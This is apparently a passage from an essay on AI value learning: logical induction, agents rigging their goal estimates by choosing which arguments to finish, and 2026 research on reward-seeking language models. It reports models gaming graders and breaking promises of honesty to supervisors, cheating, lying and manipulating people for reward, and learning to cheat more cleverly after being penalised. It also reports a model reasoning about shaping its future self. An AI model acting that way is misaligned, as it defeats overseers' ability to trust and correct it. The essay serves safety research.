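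*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns such probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and refines them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement each day is the price at which it will buy or sell shares, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that computes its trades reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits from it.

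Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 10 cents for every digit in an endless series it can't yet compute, although a fifth of the digits are 7s. A trader could buy every share and gain an average of 10 cents on each, without end. A logical inductor must therefore eventually move its price to about 20 cents, even though it still can't compute the digits. *Logical Induction* proves several results of this kind. The algorithm learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the statements, and its beliefs about its own current beliefs become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a logical inductor strongly trusts its own reasoning. This self-trust is the nearest counterpart to conservation of expected evidence, because traders could profit from a price that predictably rose.

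These guarantees do not apply to any particular date. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, traders would make a large but finite profit during those days, and the altered reasoner would still meet the definition.

A value learner has to act at some point, and it has only one goal to estimate. "C returns U" is a single statement, so a trader who bets a limited amount on it can win only a limited amount, however bad the price is. The price would end up at 0 or 1 once the learner had run C, but the designers may have chosen a C that nobody will ever be able to run. Without running C, the learner can still test its judgment on smaller computations by checking whether claims it considers 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. This helps only if C resembles those computations. A good record of predicting what simulated people conclude after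 an hour's discussion is weak evidence of skill at predicting what they would conclude after a million years.

### Choosing which arguments to consider

An agent with limited time must decide what to think about, and this choice lets it steer its own estimate. In a constructed version of the cake-or-death problem, C returns one of the two goals, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It also has two arguments about what C returns, and it can tell from their opening lines that one supports death and the other supports cake. But its estimate changes only when it works through an argument in full.

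| What the agent works through | Its later probability for death | Score by the future estimate | Score by the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither argument | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the argument for death | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Only the argument for cake | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Both arguments | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent causes three deaths in every row, and the rows differ only in how confident it is that this is right. If it scores by its future estimate, it works through the argument for death and then stops. It would give up as much as 0.6 to work through that argument, even though doing so doesn't change what it does.

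The agent can expect its probability for death to end up at 0.7 under one policy and at 0.3 under another. The last step of the derivation requires this expected probability to be the same under every policy, so the step fails even though the agent can't change C's output. In Armstrong's terms, the learning process is riggable. An incoherent evidence model causes the same failure, but designers can hope to write a coherent one. Here the expected probabilities differ because the agent hasn't had time to work out what it already has the means to know.

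An ideal Bayesian agent would have no such opportunity. If the opening lines showed that an argument favoured death, the agent would take that into account at once, and on average the rest of the argument wouldn't move its estimate. A logical inductor tends towards this behaviour in the long run. But a real agent may foresee the direction of an argument without knowing how much weight it deserves, because the agent has to work through the argument to judge that.

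The agent can also choose when to stop thinking, but this wouldn't help a Bayesian agent. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and keeps thinking until its probability for death either reaches 0.7 or falls to 0. It will reach 0.7 five times in seven, and its average final estimate is still 0.5. Now suppose a non-Bayesian agent always thinks of supporting arguments before objections, so its estimate rises to 0.8 in the first hour and returns to 0.5 in the second. If it knows this about itself, it can stop after an hour and score 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. People do something similar when they stop checking a calculation once it gives the answer they hoped for.

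An agent that does not follow Bayes' rule still faces a choice between the two estimates. Acting on its future estimate gives it an incentive to stop reasoning at a convenient moment. Acting on its current estimate does not, provided the agent also uses its current beliefs about how reliable its later reasoning will be. But those beliefs may be wrong. If the agent underrates a line of reasoning that would correct it, it won't spend time on that reasoning, which is a mild form of lock-in.

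Limited reasoning can cause an agent to make mistakes even when it has no motive to deceive itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world and can't store even one complete hypothesis about it. The agent therefore has to update in ways that don't fit the Bayesian framework, and many theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

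Their best example is an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This agent can end up taking the $5. Suppose it found a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and $0 if it takes the $10. It would then take the $5, so "I take the $10" would be false. In logic a false statement implies anything, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" would be true. The statement the agent proved would therefore be true if it could be proved. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, one can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

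More thinking produces this error rather than correcting it. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that acts on whichever proof it finds first, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches. The example raises another problem for the derivation, which needs a probability P(h | π) for every policy π. If the agent can predict its decision with certainty, it gives every other policy a probability of zero, and P(h | π) for those policies is zero divided by zero.

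### Learning how people want the agent to learn

In an article on Arbital, Christiano proposes a remedy that doesn't need a posterior over goals. If asked whether the delivery robot should avoid him so that he couldn't correct it, the user would obviously say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns where he wants the item delivered. Christiano calls such attitudes "preferences about process".

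What the robot learns here isn't quite what the user values, because the user has no fundamental interest in how the robot reasons. Christiano says the learned "values" work more like robust instructions. Agents that choose whatever their user would approve of learn this way, as do agents that imitate their user. Both may still take extra steps to gather information, because the user can see that it is useful and would want them to get it.

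Christiano thinks both remedies are viable and that an agent needs at least one. He finds the fixed referent more intuitively attractive and relatively easy to implement in simple domains. In general, though, the robot can't calculate the posterior over utility functions, which makes the approach "much more philosophically subtle". It commits designers to the Bayesian framework and raises hard questions about how to combine different people's preferences and how to handle moral uncertainty. Preferences about process seem more ad hoc to him, but very easy to adapt to reasoners that have limited memory and can only approximate.

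The agent with two arguments shows why. It could resist the temptation by Bayesian means only if it knew how much weight each argument deserves before working through either. With Christiano's other approach, it only has to predict what its user would think of an agent that reads the argument it expects to like and then stops. Most people would disapprove, and the agent can predict this without knowing anything about C.

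This approach also has limits. A user who can easily judge a detour around a restaurant may have no opinion about the order in which an agent should examine ten thousand lemmas. The agent also has to predict the user's opinion correctly. If it plans ahead to win the user's actual approval, instead of choosing each step by the approval it now predicts, it has a motive to influence what the user approves of.

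### What changes when a network learns

In a value learner, the probabilities over goals are separate from the rule that turns them into choices. A trained neural network need not have this separation, because training adjusts whichever parameters improve the score. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to stop flattering people. The chatbot may come to believe that people dislike flattery, lose an inclination to flatter, or pick up a habit of not flattering in conversations that resemble the training ones. These changes would look the same during training, but only the change of belief corresponds to learning more about a fixed goal.

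Modification-Considering Value Learning, a method from Opryshko and colleagues, works without that division. It treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. An experience consists of a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. When the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method copies the agent and runs two short forecasts of its training, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, which it holds fixed for the comparison. The agent keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

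They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Every task contained a way to collect reward without doing what the designers intended. In one, an agent is meant to push a box up, but a faulty square pays 5 points each time the agent presses it, and pressing it repeatedly means pushing the box down. In another, a robot arm earns a one-off bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Standard learners exploited these faults. Learners with the filter performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward, and in the robot tasks they did much better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training. In a version of the box task where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with pushing the box up, the filter accepted every experience.

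Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never wrong by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would make the agent worse by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would make it better by more than 2ε. If ε is 3, for example, the filter could still reject an improvement of 5.

The method depends on giving the agent initial experiences that contain no exploitation of the reward. The researchers collected these in safe versions of the gridworld tasks, while random behaviour was enough for the robots. In a tomato-watering task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the filter worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

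These experiments show that the current-estimate rule can prevent tampering while an agent keeps improving. They don't test whether the current and future estimates can be made to agree, because the agent has no uncertainty about which goal is correct and no evidence model for finding out. Their version of the rocks-and-diamonds world keeps a switch that corrupts the reward but leaves out the original's user, so there is no one who could correct the agent. A user would be a hard case for the filter, since a genuine correction and a corrupted reward both arrive as rewards that the agent's model didn't predict. An agent with a fixed referent would consider which of them is evidence about its goal, while the filter checks only whether learning from either would make the agent worse by its present standard.

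### Models that believe their grader and their users disagree

Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models, partly on tasks that an automated grader scores. A model trained this way might do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and nobody can tell which when both lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another in which these preferences are reversed. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set and compared how the copies behaved on a task that didn't mention these preferences.

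They used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might not treat the prompt as true, or might respond to it as a test.

The models were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

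Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints leaned further towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, such as double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties who weren't graders, the models' leanings changed comparatively little or not at all. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, and by 86 points after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests.

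The late checkpoint behaves somewhat like an agent whose goal is given by description. When its beliefs about what "the grader" rewards change, its behavior changes to match, much as Bostrom's agent would act differently if it learned something new about the sheet in the envelope. So ordinary training can produce a system that acts on its beliefs about a goal, without anyone designing it to. Unfortunately, the goal described here is the wrong one, namely what a grader will reward. A capable agent may also be able to influence that, as it might influence what someone puts in an envelope an hour from now.

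The experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it could influence the grader. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Fine-tuning on documents may also change more than the model's beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. Comparing two copies removes this effect only if it is equal in both.

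### Which traits spread during training

Højmark and colleagues measured a trait becoming stronger, and other recent work tries to explain why this happens. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

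*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, for a similar purpose. If w is the factor by which selection multiplies a type of response, and s is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others, selection changes the trait's average frequency by

Cov(w, s) / average w

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader. These earn 0.8 on average and the other half earn 0.6. If training multiplied each kind in proportion to its reward, the covariance would be 0.05 and the average 0.7, so the share of grader-reasoning responses would rise by about 0.07, from 0.5 to 0.57. Nobody has to reward the reasoning itself.

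The paper first tests this on a simple table of prompts and possible actions. Each action has or lacks a trait, and its reward depends on its hidden quality. The researchers kept the reward the same and varied the trait's correlation with quality. Traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The researchers then measured traits in small language models in the same way.

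Variety in training may favour the pursuit of reward. A habit that suits one type of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas a policy of working out what is being rewarded and doing it is reinforced on nearly all tasks. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to take over. The boundary between the conditions where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when rarity and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the pattern of thought that ends up behind a behaviour also depends on which patterns the model had before training, because patterns that are already common are reinforced more.

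This work suggests that an agent whose goal is a fixed computation would be hard to train, though none of it involves such an agent. A disposition to pursue C's output becomes more common only to the extent that it earns reward. A model that follows C scores no better than one that follows the grader when C and the grader agree, and scores worse when they disagree. Designers could try to make the disposition common before reinforcement learning begins and rely on this early lead to preserve it, but they would still have to find out whether it had survived.

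### Would approximately Bayesian behaviour be enough?

One could reply that no agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, and that an agent that nearly follows it should have nearly the right incentives. This reply is partly right. In the constructed cake-or-death example, if no policy can move the agent's expected probability for death by more than 0.01, the agent can gain at most about 0.03 by steering that probability, so even a modest loss from steering would outweigh the gain.

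But the bound has to hold for every policy the agent might choose, and a small average error doesn't ensure this. Suppose the agent can choose among a thousand lines of reasoning. Each would leave its probability for death near 0.5, with errors that average zero and are typically about 0.1. If the agent could foresee where each one leads, it could pick the most favourable, which would probably raise that probability to about 0.82. Its score would rise from 1.5 to almost 2.5, even though its reasoning is unbiased. An agent that plans better can find and exploit more of its own errors.

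The agent's planning is then like a trader betting against the agent's beliefs. A logical inductor would prevent any efficient trader from profiting forever, which is roughly the protection we want. However, the agent's planning, unlike a trader in that market, also determines which proofs the reasoner will see next. A value learner might also have to make only one crucial decision, and a guarantee against endless exploitation still permits one large mistake.

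People usually argue that trained networks are approximately Bayesian by comparing training to Bayesian inference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes training as selection among cognitive patterns. A pattern's final influence depends on how likely it was before training and on how training selects it, which Redwood notes resembles updating a prior. The arithmetic can be the same as in Bayes' rule. The share of responses that involved reasoning about the grader went from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.7, which has the form P(G) × P(e | G) / P(e).

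Still, Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the evidence well, whereas training gives more weight to patterns that earn reward, even by fooling the grader. A value learner with a good evidence model would recognise that a rating it had produced by deception was uninformative and learn nothing from it, but training would reinforce the deception. So even if training were exactly Bayesian in form, it might not produce a model with accurate beliefs about what its designers want. A model could also affect this "updating" by choosing how to behave during training. In *Misaligned!*, thezvi quotes an Apollo Research finding that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions might shape its future self.

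### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Another objection is that "estimating a goal" misdescribes what trained systems do. Højmark and colleagues, citing Alex Turner, note that a model can keep earning high reward without having any concept of reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded, but the reward is no more the model's goal than a chisel is the goal of a sculpture. They mention a well-known agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right through each level, and ran past the coin when it was somewhere else.

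Brown and Young (2026) studied such failures in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They identify salient features as a driving factor. An agent that has learned to pursue a salient feature has no estimate of a correct goal, so it makes little sense to ask whether it uses its current estimate or its future one.

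Evidence from some large language models points the other way. The later o3 checkpoints clearly responded to what they believed a grader wanted. Christiano, who proposed the fixed referent, now argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

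A model may also pursue reward only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model readily hacked and cheated on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But a prompt could get it to do such things by announcing that it would be graded, if its surroundings also contained a visible grader.

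The objection is right about only some trained agents, and it doesn't save the proposal in either case. An agent that runs to the right follows a fixed habit and has no beliefs about a goal, so it has no estimate to improve. A model that seeks the grader's approval does have beliefs about a goal, but it may be able to change what the goal refers to.

Højmark and colleagues' method could help test whether a model has the kind of goal the proposal requires. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different things about what C returns and see whether their behaviour differs accordingly. They would then have to make it easy for both copies to corrupt their evidence about C, or to stop thinking at a convenient point, and see whether either does.
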